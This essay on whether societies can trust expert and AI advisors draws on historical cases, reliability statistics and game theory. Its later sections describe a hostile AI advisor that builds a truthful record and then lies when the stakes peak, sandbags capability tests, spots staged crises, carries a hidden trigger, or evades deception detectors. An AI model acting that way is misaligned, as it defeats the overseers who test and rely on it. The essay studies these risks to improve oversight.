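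Several people could have stopped this. A foreign intelligence service controlled access to Curveball, would not let the Americans question him, and said he spoke no English. An American official who met him in 2000 for a medical evaluation found that his English was excellent and that he had a terrible hangover. In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the foreign service told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the CIA had plenty of other evidence. The false appearance of many sources had reassured one of the few people who knew that the main source might be unreliable.

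At a meeting that December, one of the division chief's colleagues argued that nobody should rely on Curveball. The analyst who knew the case best disagreed, and the official who had called the meeting looked to her for answers. Secretary of State Colin Powell, unaware of the doubts, presented Curveball's claims to the United Nations on 5 February 2003. UN inspectors were in Iraq at the time, and in early March they reported finding no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began two weeks later.

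Investigators with access to Iraq soon found evidence the analysts had missed. Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began, and travel records showed that he was outside Iraq when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident there. The CIA questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew all his reports.

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) points to a story late in the commission's account about two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" over Curveball. At least one of them reported the doubts from Iraq after the invasion, so the story can't explain the estimate. It does help explain why the CIA took so long to admit the mistake, and analysts who saw what happened would have had reason to keep later doubts to themselves.

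### Two cases that went well

Relying on a small group of experts can also work very well. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against smallpox, which was still infecting more than ten million people a year. Governments worldwide followed the advice of a small team in Geneva. The original plan relied heavily on vaccinating at least 80 per cent of each population. But in Nigeria, the American doctor William Foege and his colleagues were short of vaccine, so they searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case. The disease stopped spreading even though most people in the area were still unvaccinated, and the campaign made the method central. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Before the organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, it sent independent commissions to look for cases and offered $1,000 to anyone who found one.

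Air accident investigation is similarly concentrated. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates nearly every civil crash. In 1991 a Boeing 737 crashed near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people aboard, and the board could not determine why. Another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132. After a pilot survived a similar loss of control in 1996, investigators traced the problem to a valve that could make the rudder move the opposite way from what the pilot intended. The board reopened the Colorado Springs case and published a new finding in 2001.

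The number of advisors seems to have mattered less in these cases than whether people with no stake in the advice could see its results and report them safely. The smallpox team succeeded without a rival, whereas investors had three large rating agencies and the American government had fifteen intelligence agencies, and both were still misinformed. Villagers could recognize smallpox, and the organization paid people to prove it wrong. Soviet farm workers could see that their seeds weren't germinating, but reporting it made them look like saboteurs.

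The safety board also lacks powers that Lysenko and the rating agencies had. Lysenko headed the academy that judged his critics, and a bank that ignored a rating might have been breaking the law. The board can recommend a change to the rudder, but the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to require it. The board doesn't depend on fees from aircraft makers either.

But the advice may have succeeded partly because the problems were easier. The World Health Organization also tried to eradicate malaria worldwide, starting in 1955, but gave up in 1969. Smallpox causes a visible rash, infects only humans and can be prevented with a single vaccination. Malaria spreads through mosquitoes, which became resistant to insecticides, while the parasite became resistant to drugs. Engineered pandemics and misaligned AI may be more like malaria in that they adapt to countermeasures.

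The Federal Aviation Administration trusted Boeing's own employees to do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after faulty sensors triggered their new flight-control software, and 346 people died. Investigators found the cause within months because they had wreckage and data to examine, and regulators grounded the fleet after the second crash, but an industry can learn this way only if it survives its accidents.

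### How far the comparison with AI advisors holds

A historical case can prove that a kind of failure is possible. Specialists can be punished for speaking up when an advisor is wrong, as happened to the Soviet geneticists who lost their jobs or their lives. Having several agencies check one another can also fail, as it did when fifteen of them didn't correct Curveball.

The six cases here can't show how often reliance fails or support an estimate of an advisor hazard, because they are too few and were obviously chosen for their outcomes. Suppose governments relied on a single source of advice 1,000 times, and ten of those ended in scandal while the rest went well. Historians would write books about the ten, and a reader of those books would see only failures. The worst failures may also be missing from the record, as with the nuclear false alarms.

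None of the societies that relied on these sources perished, so the cases are only indirect evidence about existential risk. The advice also sometimes harmed other people more than those who relied on it. Iraqis, for example, suffered much of the harm caused by an estimate written in Washington. An AI advisor that told one government how to deal with pandemics or nuclear rivals could likewise endanger people who had never consulted it.

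Investigators could examine an AI advisor in ways that nobody could examine Lysenko or the CIA. The WMD Commission interviewed the officials involved in the Curveball affair, but their memories conflicted. The division chief said he had warned the deputy director of the CIA in person and had mentioned the problem to the director by telephone the night before Powell's speech. Neither of them remembered a warning. An AI system's messages could be on record. Investigators could also give the system the same intelligence file without Curveball's hundred reports and see whether it still concluded that Iraq had mobile weapons factories. They could have run this test in an afternoon before the war and learned that the conclusion depended on Curveball.

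Outsiders have this advantage only if the advisor's owner lets them run such tests. Otherwise they are in much the same position as the Americans who could not question Curveball. The advantage also depends on someone wanting to check. The CIA could have counted Curveball's reports in 2002 without any AI system, but the estimate still went out with a claim of multiple sources.

The historical record looks too reassuring as a guide to AI advisors because they can be copied. Lysenko's doctrine spread slowly and unevenly, even among the Soviet Union's allies. Borinskaya and colleagues report that it found almost no support among East German scientists and that Hungarians were openly criticizing it by 1953. Western geneticists rejected it and went on to discover the structure of DNA, which made Lysenko's ideas look absurd even to non-biologists. Inside the Soviet Union, physics institutes began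 to shelter genetics laboratories in 1956, partly because physicists had kept their independence. The party had dropped a plan to condemn relativity and quantum physics because it needed physicists to build nuclear weapons.

Soviet biology recovered with the help of people Lysenko had never controlled. If every country had quickly adopted his biology in 1948, Soviet biologists would have had no foreign geneticists to learn from when he fell. A company could install the same AI advisor in every ministry and laboratory in the world within a week.

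## Whether a good track record justifies trust when the stakes are highest

Lysenko's record misled people partly because he got credit for other scientists' work. An AI advisor's record could be genuine and still be a poor guide to whether its most important answers are right.

The usual argument for trusting an AI advisor with a good track record is inductive. The advisor has been right in thousands of cases that people could check, so it will probably be right in the next one. This argument works well for the next X-ray after ten thousand correct diagnoses. But to justify trusting the advisor on a decision that could end civilization, the record must include a very large number of cases that resemble that decision, and the advisor must behave the same way however much depends on its answer.

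### How many successes are enough

In the early 1990s, surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a complication they had not yet seen could still happen. If nothing has gone wrong in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

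The rule follows from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance drops to 5 per cent when np is about 3, so a failure rate above about 3/n would make a clean record very unlikely. An upper limit of 1 in 100 on the failure rate therefore requires about 300 cases without a failure, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000. If the advisor fails once, the 1 in 10,000 limit requires about 47,000 cases.

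Even a catastrophic error rate of 1 in 10,000 decisions may be too high. If a country makes 1,000 important security decisions in a century and nobody catches its AI advisor's errors, that rate gives about a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe a century. Supporting a limit of 0.1 per cent a century would require about three million decisions without a catastrophic error.

Mistaking the limit for the best estimate of the failure rate can lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people who have seen no failures should use everything else they know, and warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when used to make decisions. Suppose an advisor has handled 300 cases without a failure, so its limit is 1 per cent, but similar systems usually fail about once in 1,000 cases. A government whose human experts fail once in 200 cases would keep the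 experts if it used the limit, although the advisor is probably five times as reliable.

Engineers met the same problem when they put software in charge of aircraft. Civil aviation rules called for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that software meets this standard. They calculated that if observers start with no opinion about a program, and it runs for some period without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for as long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50 per cent chance of another 1,000 and a 10 per cent chance of another 9,000. It would have to run for a billion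 hours without failing to have an even chance of running for a billion more.

People can be more confident than a track record alone justifies if they have other grounds for confidence. But Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who tests a program for a thousand hours without failure can conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million only if they essentially believed that before the test began. Nearly all the trust then comes from the other grounds rather than the track record.

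Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure, and even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years.

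An optimist can argue that an AI advisor can be tested faster than a system that flies a plane. Butler and Finelli grant that testing becomes feasible for a system that receives few inputs in real use and can process each one quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. Governments seldom have to decide whether to retaliate against a missile launch, but developers can ask a model that question as often as they like. At ten seconds a question, a thousand copies of the model would answer three million questions in about eight hours.

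But somebody also has to decide whether each answer is right, which Butler and Finelli note often takes much longer than producing it. If an expert spent an hour on each of the three million answers, the marking would take about 1,700 working years. A program could do it faster. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject 18 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They observed that cheap computing had made very long tests possible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test set-up and the marking could be trusted.

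A long record may also cover several versions of an advisor, because developers repair the faults they find. They find the common ones first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it might be. The successes before a repair are therefore weaker evidence about the repaired program.

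Replacing a model is a much bigger change than repairing one. The same paper considers how far people should trust a new product because its makers' methods have always worked before. Someone who starts with no opinion about the methods and has seen n successes in n attempts should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a company that had produced ten trustworthy advisors in a row would have an 11 in 12 chance (about 92 per cent) of producing an eleventh. OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was reportedly more deceptive than its predecessor, suggests that failure is a real possibility.

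None of this rules out very reliable systems. *Design for Validation* describes how the British aviation authority certified the Airbus A320 although Brian Perry, its head of avionics, admitted that the authority could not fully verify the plane's software. Airlines have since flown thousands of A320s, and that experience is far better evidence of safety than anything the authority had when it certified the plane. An AI advisor can't build a similar record on human extinction, because no one would survive a failure to learn from it.

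### Whether past cases resemble the decision that matters

The calculations so far assume that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases in which people will rely on the advisor. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program can be reliable for one user but not for another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one setting from tests in another.

Suppose an advisor answers 30,000 test questions correctly, but only three of them resemble a decision about engineered pandemics. If all 30,000 were relevant to such decisions, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be about 1 in 10,000. With only three relevant questions, the limit is about 63 per cent, because an advisor that fails that often would still get three in a row right about one time in twenty.

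That is too pessimistic if the other 29,997 answers reveal a general skill. Someone who reasons well about trade, epidemics and elections probably won't reason badly about bioweapons. Testers could measure how well the skill transfers by keeping whole subjects out of the model's training and then asking about them. If accuracy fell from 98 per cent on familiar subjects to 96 per cent on unfamiliar ones, a government could reasonably hope for similar accuracy on a new kind of threat. If it fell to 60 per cent, the government would know that the headline figure was nearly useless for judging advice on such a threat. Any estimate based on these tests would still be a guess, because the new threat would be less familiar than any subject tested, but it would be a better guess than either 63 per cent or 1 in 10,000.

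Testers also can't wait a century to score a long-range forecast. Forethought suggests training models only on texts from before a strict cut-off date, so that researchers can test them on later events that aren't in their training data. A model trained on nothing written after 1935 could forecast how new weapons would change war over the next fifty years, and historians could mark its answer immediately. This seems one of the most promising ways to test long-range judgement, but it can't test models on many existential decisions, because history contains few.

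Scoring becomes harder still when people act on a forecast. Suppose an advisor gives a 40 per cent chance that a certain laboratory will leak a dangerous virus within a year. The government closes the laboratory and nothing leaks. The warning then looks like a poor forecast, although it may have prevented a pandemic, and a rival advisor that put the chance at zero gets a perfect score. Testers can avoid some of this by scoring only forecasts that nobody saw, but then they learn nothing about how the advisor performs when people act on its forecasts.

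Forethought thinks there is plenty of time to deal with forecasts that affect their own outcomes, because people would have to trust AI forecasters a great deal before this became a serious problem. That is reasonable for most uses, but a government that hands decisions about survival to an advisor already trusts it that much. If the advisor earned its record while few people acted on its forecasts, those conditions no longer hold, because its success has led people to act on them.

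### An advisor that waits

More tests and better-chosen questions help identify an advisor that makes mistakes, but they may not identify one that answers truthfully only as long as doing so serves its purposes.

In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel models someone who must repeatedly decide whether to believe an advisor whose motives are uncertain. The advisor may be a friend, who wants the same outcomes, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Only actions can show reliability, so the advisor becomes credible by giving accurate and useful information. An enemy therefore has a reason to act like a friend for a while, then exploit that credibility by lying when enough depends on it.

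A simplified example shows why an enemy posing as an advisor might tell the truth at first. A government asks for advice on ten decisions worth 1 point each, then on one worth 100. It believes the advisor until it catches a lie, and never afterwards. When the advice is true, the government gains the value of the decision and the enemy loses the same amount. A successful lie does the reverse. An enemy who lies on the first decision gains 1 point and loses all influence. One who tells the truth ten times and then lies loses 10 points, gains 100 and finishes 90 ahead. A loyal advisor would also have given ten true answers, so the government cannot use the record to tell the two apart before the decision that matters most.

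Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that later models often have the same pattern, in which an advisor builds trust early and exploits it later. In their own model, a spy holds back secret information for a time so that his target will think him ignorant and act more openly. An AI system could similarly underperform on tests of dangerous abilities so that its users think it too weak to need watching.

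People protect their credibility in practice too. In an experiment by Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), reported in *Fool Me Once*, leaders knew more than their followers about the returns on a joint investment and often stood to gain more from it. The leaders passed up chances to recommend investments that might have paid off for them, which made followers more likely to take their advice. This is evidence that people will give something up to keep others' trust, but it doesn't show that they would use that trust to cause a disaster.

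Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little the record reveals about such an advisor. Suppose a government thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its advisor is honest and a 10 per cent chance that it is hostile. It then sees 30,000 correct answers. Let r be the chance that an honest advisor would produce this record. If a hostile one would produce it with the same chance, then

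chance that the advisor is honest = (0.9 × r)/(0.9 × r + 0.1 × r) = 0.9

The value of r cancels out. The government is exactly as sure as before, and another million correct answers would not change that.

The government can learn something from the record if some hostile advisors are careless. Suppose half of the hostile advisors would lie about once in every 1,000 answers, while the other half would wait until the stakes are highest. After 30,000 correct answers, the government can practically rule out the careless ones, and the chance that its advisor is honest rises to 94.7 per cent. A longer record can't raise that chance further, because it can't rule out the advisors that wait.

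Whether 94.7 per cent is enough depends on the decision. If bad advice would do as much harm as good advice would do good, the government should follow the advisor whenever it is more likely than not to be honest. If a hostile advisor could do a hundred times as much harm as an honest one could do good, the government needs to be more than 99 per cent sure. The same record can therefore justify following an advisor on vaccine stocks but not on missile defence.

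In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the AI version of this danger the "treacherous turn". A misaligned system cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off. Once it is too strong to stop, it pursues its own aims. Bostrom imagines a period in which AI systems cause fewer accidents as they become more intelligent, so experts conclude that smarter systems are safer. This conclusion fits all their evidence, but it no longer holds once the systems are clever enough to plan ahead.

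He also describes a turn that involves no deceit. A system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy may do so by being helpful, until it is capable enough to do so by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. It has the same badly chosen goal throughout, and being helpful was the best way to reach that goal when the system had fewer options.

In Sobel's model, an enemy advisor has something to lose, because a lie ends his influence. This is why Sobel can use the model to explain how long relationships work without binding contracts. A doctor who lies for money risks losing a career's worth of future patients. That deterrent disappears when one lie would give the advisor permanent control or leave nobody alive to punish it. An existential decision is close to the last round of the game, when reputation gives the least protection.

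Under the calculation, good behaviour doesn't make an advisor more suspect. Someone who starts with a one-in-a-million estimate that the advisor is hostile keeps that estimate after seeing it behave well. This partly answers the objection that the treacherous turn seems impossible to refute because good behaviour counts as evidence of patience. The disagreement is about the starting estimate, which evidence about how developers trained the system can change.

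Another objection is that a perfect deceiver is unlikely to appear before weaker systems have tried to deceive people and done it badly, as current systems do when they claim to have finished work they haven't. This is a good reason to expect some warning. It is less reassuring if developers respond to every clumsy deception by training the model until they no longer see any, because they can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it has become honest or better at hiding deception.

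### Raising the stakes slowly

If a good record covers only small decisions, a natural remedy is to give the advisor slightly larger ones each time. An incompetent advisor will then probably fail while the damage is still bearable. Whether this also exposes a hostile advisor depends on how fast the stakes rise.

In the simplified version of Sobel's model, if each decision matters one and a half times as much as the one before, a hostile advisor does best to lie at once, because each truthful answer loses it more points than waiting adds to the value of its lie. If each decision matters three times as much as the last, the advisor does best to wait for the most important one. If each matters exactly twice as much, the timing makes no difference, since a lie at any point leaves the advisor 1 point ahead.

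A government could try to keep the stakes of each decision below double those of the last. But this works only on an enemy that loses as much by helping people as they gain. A misaligned AI system may not care at all about trade policy or hospital budgets. If it gives up nothing by being helpful, any increase in the stakes gives it a reason to wait. It is also hard to see how small increases could lead all the way to an existential decision. A country can reconsider its choice of advisor after losing a trade dispute, a harbour or even a war, but not after human extinction.

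Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, analyse rising stakes in a relationship where the advisor's aims are public but the recipient of the advice may be secretly biased. When the possible bias is large and the recipient's initial reputation is bad enough, the arrangement that is best for everyone starts with small stakes and increases them. A biased recipient often behaves well to keep receiving honest information for the bigger decisions ahead.

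This is encouraging if the aim is to get useful work out of someone with doubtful motives, but less so for a government that wants to learn what those motives are. In the model, neither side wants the biased party to reveal itself at the start, because communication would then break down. The stakes rise at the rate that leaves the biased party indifferent between behaving well and pursuing its own interests. Atakan and colleagues also find that when the potential conflict is larger, the stakes should start smaller and grow faster. Most of what matters then comes late in the relationship, after a long period of good behaviour when little was at stake.

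Users such as governments could give a hostile advisor less reason to wait for a high-stakes decision before lying, by making it uncertain whether they will keep using it. Suppose the stakes double at each step, the advisor loses nothing by being helpful, and it expects only a 40 per cent chance of still being in use at the next step. Lying now is worth 1 point, while waiting to lie about a decision worth 2 points is worth 0.8 points on average. A hostile advisor that reasons this way will lie early. Users have to bear the harm from that lie, so they should create the uncertainty while the stakes are low enough that they can recover from a bad decision.

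### Staging a crisis

Testers can also make a low-stakes decision look like a high-stakes one. They might show the advisor forged intelligence reports, a simulated missile launch and a minister who seems ready to do whatever it recommends. If a hostile advisor believes it has a real chance to do harm, it will mislead the testers, and the damage will be confined to the test.

Staged crises can deter or expose a misleading advisor even if it suspects they are staged. Suppose the advisor would gain 100 points by misleading people in a real crisis and lose 1 point if it were caught doing so in a staged one. It would expect to gain from misleading them only if it thought the chance that the crisis was real was at least about 1 per cent. If testers stage 999 crises for every real one, and the advisor can't tell them apart, that chance is 0.1 per cent, so it will hold back every time, including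 in the real crisis. If it could gain 10,000 points, it would take the risk, but testers would then almost certainly catch it in a staged crisis before a real one occurred.

All this depends on the advisor not being able to easily tell fake crises from real ones. AI models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and in some experiments they have behaved better when they did. Real crises also leave traces that are hard to forge, such as thousands of news reports, moving markets and messages from other governments. An advisor with live internet access could look for them. Testers could cut off its access, but it might then learn that losing access means a test. If such clues raised the chance that a crisis was real from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the advisor in the example would no longer hold back.

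Capture creates a different problem, because whoever controls the advisor can give it a hidden loyalty that takes effect only on a signal no tester would find by chance. If the signal is a certain sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. Adversarial testing is much better at catching an advisor that decides for itself when to deceive than one that deceives only when given a secret signal.

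### Looking inside the system

If an honest and a hostile advisor would give the same answers, distinguishing them requires other evidence. Researchers can record an AI model's internal activity when it tells the truth and when it lies on instruction, then train a detector on the difference.

Suppose such a detector raises the alarm for 90 per cent of hostile advisors and, by mistake, for 5 per cent of honest ones. If the government starts out 90 per cent sure that its advisor is honest, a clean result makes it 98.8 per cent sure. Correct answers could never make it that sure if hostile advisors all wait. An alarm would lower the figure to 33 per cent.

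The detector's 90 per cent catch rate is hard to confirm. Researchers can measure it only on systems they know to be deceptive, usually because they made them so, and a system that became deceptive by itself may work differently inside. If the detector catches only 30 per cent of such systems, a clean result raises the government's confidence to just 92.4 per cent. The detector's record, like the advisor's, is therefore informative only if the test cases are comparable to the real ones. Developers can also make a good detector unreliable by retraining a model whenever the detector flags it, since the model may learn to avoid detection.

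### Safety cases

A government can combine all this evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, for example that an advisor won't cause a catastrophe in ten years of service at a health ministry. It then divides this into smaller claims, such as "the advisor is honest" and "staff would catch a dangerous recommendation", and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each.

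Industries that run dangerous equipment have used safety cases for decades, and Britain's Ministry of Defence has asked contractors for similar cases about software. The older approach required developers to follow a list of good practices. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrase one aviation standard as demanding a very low chance of failure and then, because nobody could prove it, certifying the software by another, insufficient method. Following a list shows that developers were careful, but in a safety case they have to explain why their care was enough. If the only evidence that an advisor is honest is 30,000 correct answers, a reader can see that the argument doesn't address an advisor that waits until the stakes are high to deceive.

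Littlewood and Strigini distinguish evidence that a system seldom fails from evidence that it has no fault at all. A track record mostly provides the first kind, but safety cases can also use the second. An advisor that fails on average once in 10,000 decisions has only a 5 per cent chance of advising on 30,000 without a failure. If a government is instead 95 per cent sure that an advisor has no hostile aim and will never acquire one, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that no such aim will ever cause a catastrophe, however many decisions the advisor advises on. Inspecting a system and how developers trained it could, in principle, provide evidence that it has no fault, although present methods fall well short of that.

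But a safety case is reliable only if its assumptions are correct. Suppose a case concludes that the risk of catastrophe is one in a million, and reviewers are 99 per cent confident that its reasoning is sound. If the reasoning is wrong, they think the risk could be 5 per cent. The total risk is then about 0.05 per cent, or 500 times the figure in the conclusion, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake in the argument. More testing won't reduce that chance much if the mistake lies in how the testers chose the questions. Independent reviewers might reduce it, particularly if, unlike most developers who write safety cases, they gain nothing from the system's approval.

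Littlewood and Strigini also warn that people tend to set stricter targets without getting better at checking whether systems meet them. The target for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station was a one in ten million chance of failure each time it was called on. For a newer British reactor design, the target was one in a billion. When the evidence can't support the target, they say, people can decline to use the system, use it with limited confidence, or set a less strict target, at least at first. They regard setting a less strict target as a political decision about acceptable risk, which nobody should disguise as a technical finding.

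## Whether people will still be able to check AI advice after generations of using it

A safety case for an AI advisor may depend on the claim that staff would catch a dangerous recommendation. That claim can be true when reviewers accept it but false forty years later, after everyone who made such decisions without the advisor has retired. A civilization that relies on AI advice for centuries would have to pass on the ability to check that advice to each new generation.

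### Four ways to lose the ability to check

People get worse at skills they don't practise. A virologist who has spent ten years approving an AI advisor's readings of genetic sequences may overlook a suspicious sequence she would once have noticed. A few months of practice might restore her skill. But her trainees learn by working with her, and if they only see her approve readings, they won't learn the skill in the first place.

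Fewer people may also train to become experts, as Kulveit and colleagues warn. A university will eventually close a virology course that attracts three students a year, leaving the next generation with fewer teachers, even if every remaining virologist is excellent.

Institutions can also lose knowledge that nobody wrote down. In the 2000s, the United States needed more of a secret material called Fogbank to refurbish its nuclear warheads. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, the responsible agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the old process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern purification removed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even a careful manual would have left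 it out.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models how unwritten knowledge passes from experts to the novices who work beside them. He finds that automating entry-level tasks can slow this process even if no novice loses a job. For example, a laboratory's best virologist might supervise six juniors, who prepare samples and learn how she judges results. If AI takes over most of the sample preparation, she needs only two juniors, and the other four find work under weaker supervisors. Output rises at first, but fewer juniors learn from her. Ide finds the opposite effect when a technology lets the best experts take on more novices.

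Finally, AI advisors can produce more advice than people have time to review. If ten officials spend a total of 400 hours a week reviewing 200 recommendations, each recommendation gets two hours. If the advisor starts producing 2,000 a week, each gets twelve minutes. The officials are as skilled as before, but they leave their successors more and more laws, budgets and software that nobody has properly examined. A new recommendation may then make sense only to someone who understands hundreds of old ones. Marchal and colleagues worry that human review of AI research could become obsolete.

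Small losses of each kind can combine into a large one. Suppose checking requires practice, trained people, unwritten knowledge and review time, and each of these shrinks by 8.5 per cent a generation. About 70 per cent of the capacity to check would then survive each generation, and 17 per cent would be left after five generations, or roughly 130 years. These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate, and new training would change them.

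| Training in each generation | Capacity after 5 generations | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | Less than 0.1% |
| Adds a fifth of the capacity the last generation had | 59% | 12% |
| Adds a fifth of the original capacity | 72% | 67% |
| Adds three-tenths of the original capacity | 100% | 100% |

The second row describes a society in which experts train their own successors, so having fewer experts means less training. In the third row, the society runs a school that stays the same size however few people practise elsewhere, and the capacity to check AI advice stops falling at about two-thirds of its original level. Such a school is much easier to set up while there are still people who can teach in it.

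### Evidence from months, not generations

No study has tracked people's ability to check AI advice across generations. Existing studies cover people who mostly learned their skills before they had AI, usually over months or less.

The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

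The study was observational, so lost skill may not be the only explanation. The centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even when they used AI in that period, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than before the system arrived. This suggests the patients or the working conditions may have changed too. The study also can't show whether the doctors would recover their skill with practice.

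*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in themselves reported more. Participants also said their effort had shifted towards verifying information and fitting the AI's answers to the task. Self-reports can't show that AI made anyone less able, and people may simply trust it more on easy tasks. But if being confident in their own ability does lead people to check the AI's answers, later generations who have never done the task unaided may check less.

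Aviation has decades more experience with automation. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the plane by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with tasks that required thought, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and recognizing that an instrument had failed. This is worrying because AI advisors mainly take over thinking. But the sample was small, and all the pilots had learned to fly by hand.

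In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that automated systems were relying on the skills of supervisors who had once done the work manually, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Airlines address this problem by regularly sending pilots to simulators to practise emergencies that most of them will never face. They do this because regulators require it and because everyone agrees on what a successful landing looks like.

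Programmers are already struggling to review the volume of AI output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, follows a company working under a "2x" mandate and identifies human review as the bottleneck. One company can't show what would happen in a government, and a company can relax its target or hire more reviewers. But code is easier to check than most advice about survival, because programmers can run it and see whether it works. If review falls behind even for code, it could fall further behind for advice that nobody can test.

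### Could a society's knowledge collapse?

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how helpful AI could gradually destroy the knowledge that makes it useful. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. People who make the effort to learn gain context-specific knowledge for themselves and add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. For example, a programmer who works out how to fix a rare bug might post the solution online. But other people get nearly all the benefit of the post, so it gives the programmer little reason to put effort into learning.

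In the basic model, AI supplies only context-specific knowledge. People who get it from AI make less effort to learn, so they contribute less general knowledge. This eventually makes their decisions worse because, under the model's assumptions, context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, just as a perfect list of symptoms is no use to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease.

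General knowledge needs constant renewal because the world changes, for example when new diseases appear. Let X be how precisely people know the general facts, E what one generation's learning adds, and d how much the world changes before the next generation. Then

1/X for the next generation = 1/(X + E) + d

If d is 0.125 and E is 4, X stays at 4. If E falls to 2 and stays there, X settles at about 3.1. Halving what people contribute therefore reduces their general knowledge by less than a quarter. Collapse requires a further effect, in which shrinking general knowledge makes learning less rewarding, so people learn even less.

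Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. When little general knowledge is left, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter, but also lowers the reward for effort by about 29 per cent. If people respond by cutting their effort to a quarter, they still do just enough. This corresponds to an elasticity of 4, meaning that effort falls by about 4 per cent when its reward falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is lower, a society with very little general knowledge recovers, though more accurate AI still leaves it with less than it would otherwise have. If the elasticity is higher, a society whose general knowledge falls below a certain level loses all of it, and if AI is accurate enough, every society does.

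An elasticity of 4 seems high. In 2011, Raj Chetty and colleagues reviewed research on how people's working hours respond to pay and found elasticities well below 1, although people might give up learning more readily than paid work. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, complain that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the result depends. The elasticity probably also varies between professions. Acemoglu and his co-authors point out that doctors must complete years of training however little they want to study, which keeps their effort from falling too far.

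Kallel and El Louadi also doubt that the available evidence shows a collapse. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. But programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company websites. Outsiders would then find it harder to learn from them, but the knowledge wouldn't necessarily be lost. Another study found that people who wrote essays with AI had weaker brain connectivity and often couldn't quote their own essays. Kallel and El Louadi consider this weak evidence because the experiment was small and short. They add that people who save effort on one task may spend it on harder problems and contribute more to general knowledge than before.

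An extension in the original paper partly answers their objection that AI can produce general knowledge too. In it, AI generates new data without human help. The main results still hold unless these data can fully replace human learning, but some general knowledge survives even if people stop learning. Decisions could then stay good while people lose the ability to check them. For example, a health ministry might have an excellent AI-written theory of viral evolution that no virologist understands.

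Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, and so no elders who pass on what they know. She argues that including them would change the conclusions about stability. Elders could slow the decline and help a society recover from a bad generation, but they can teach only skills they once learned, and only to people who want to learn them. In Ide's model, which does have overlapping generations, automation can still slow the spread of knowledge.

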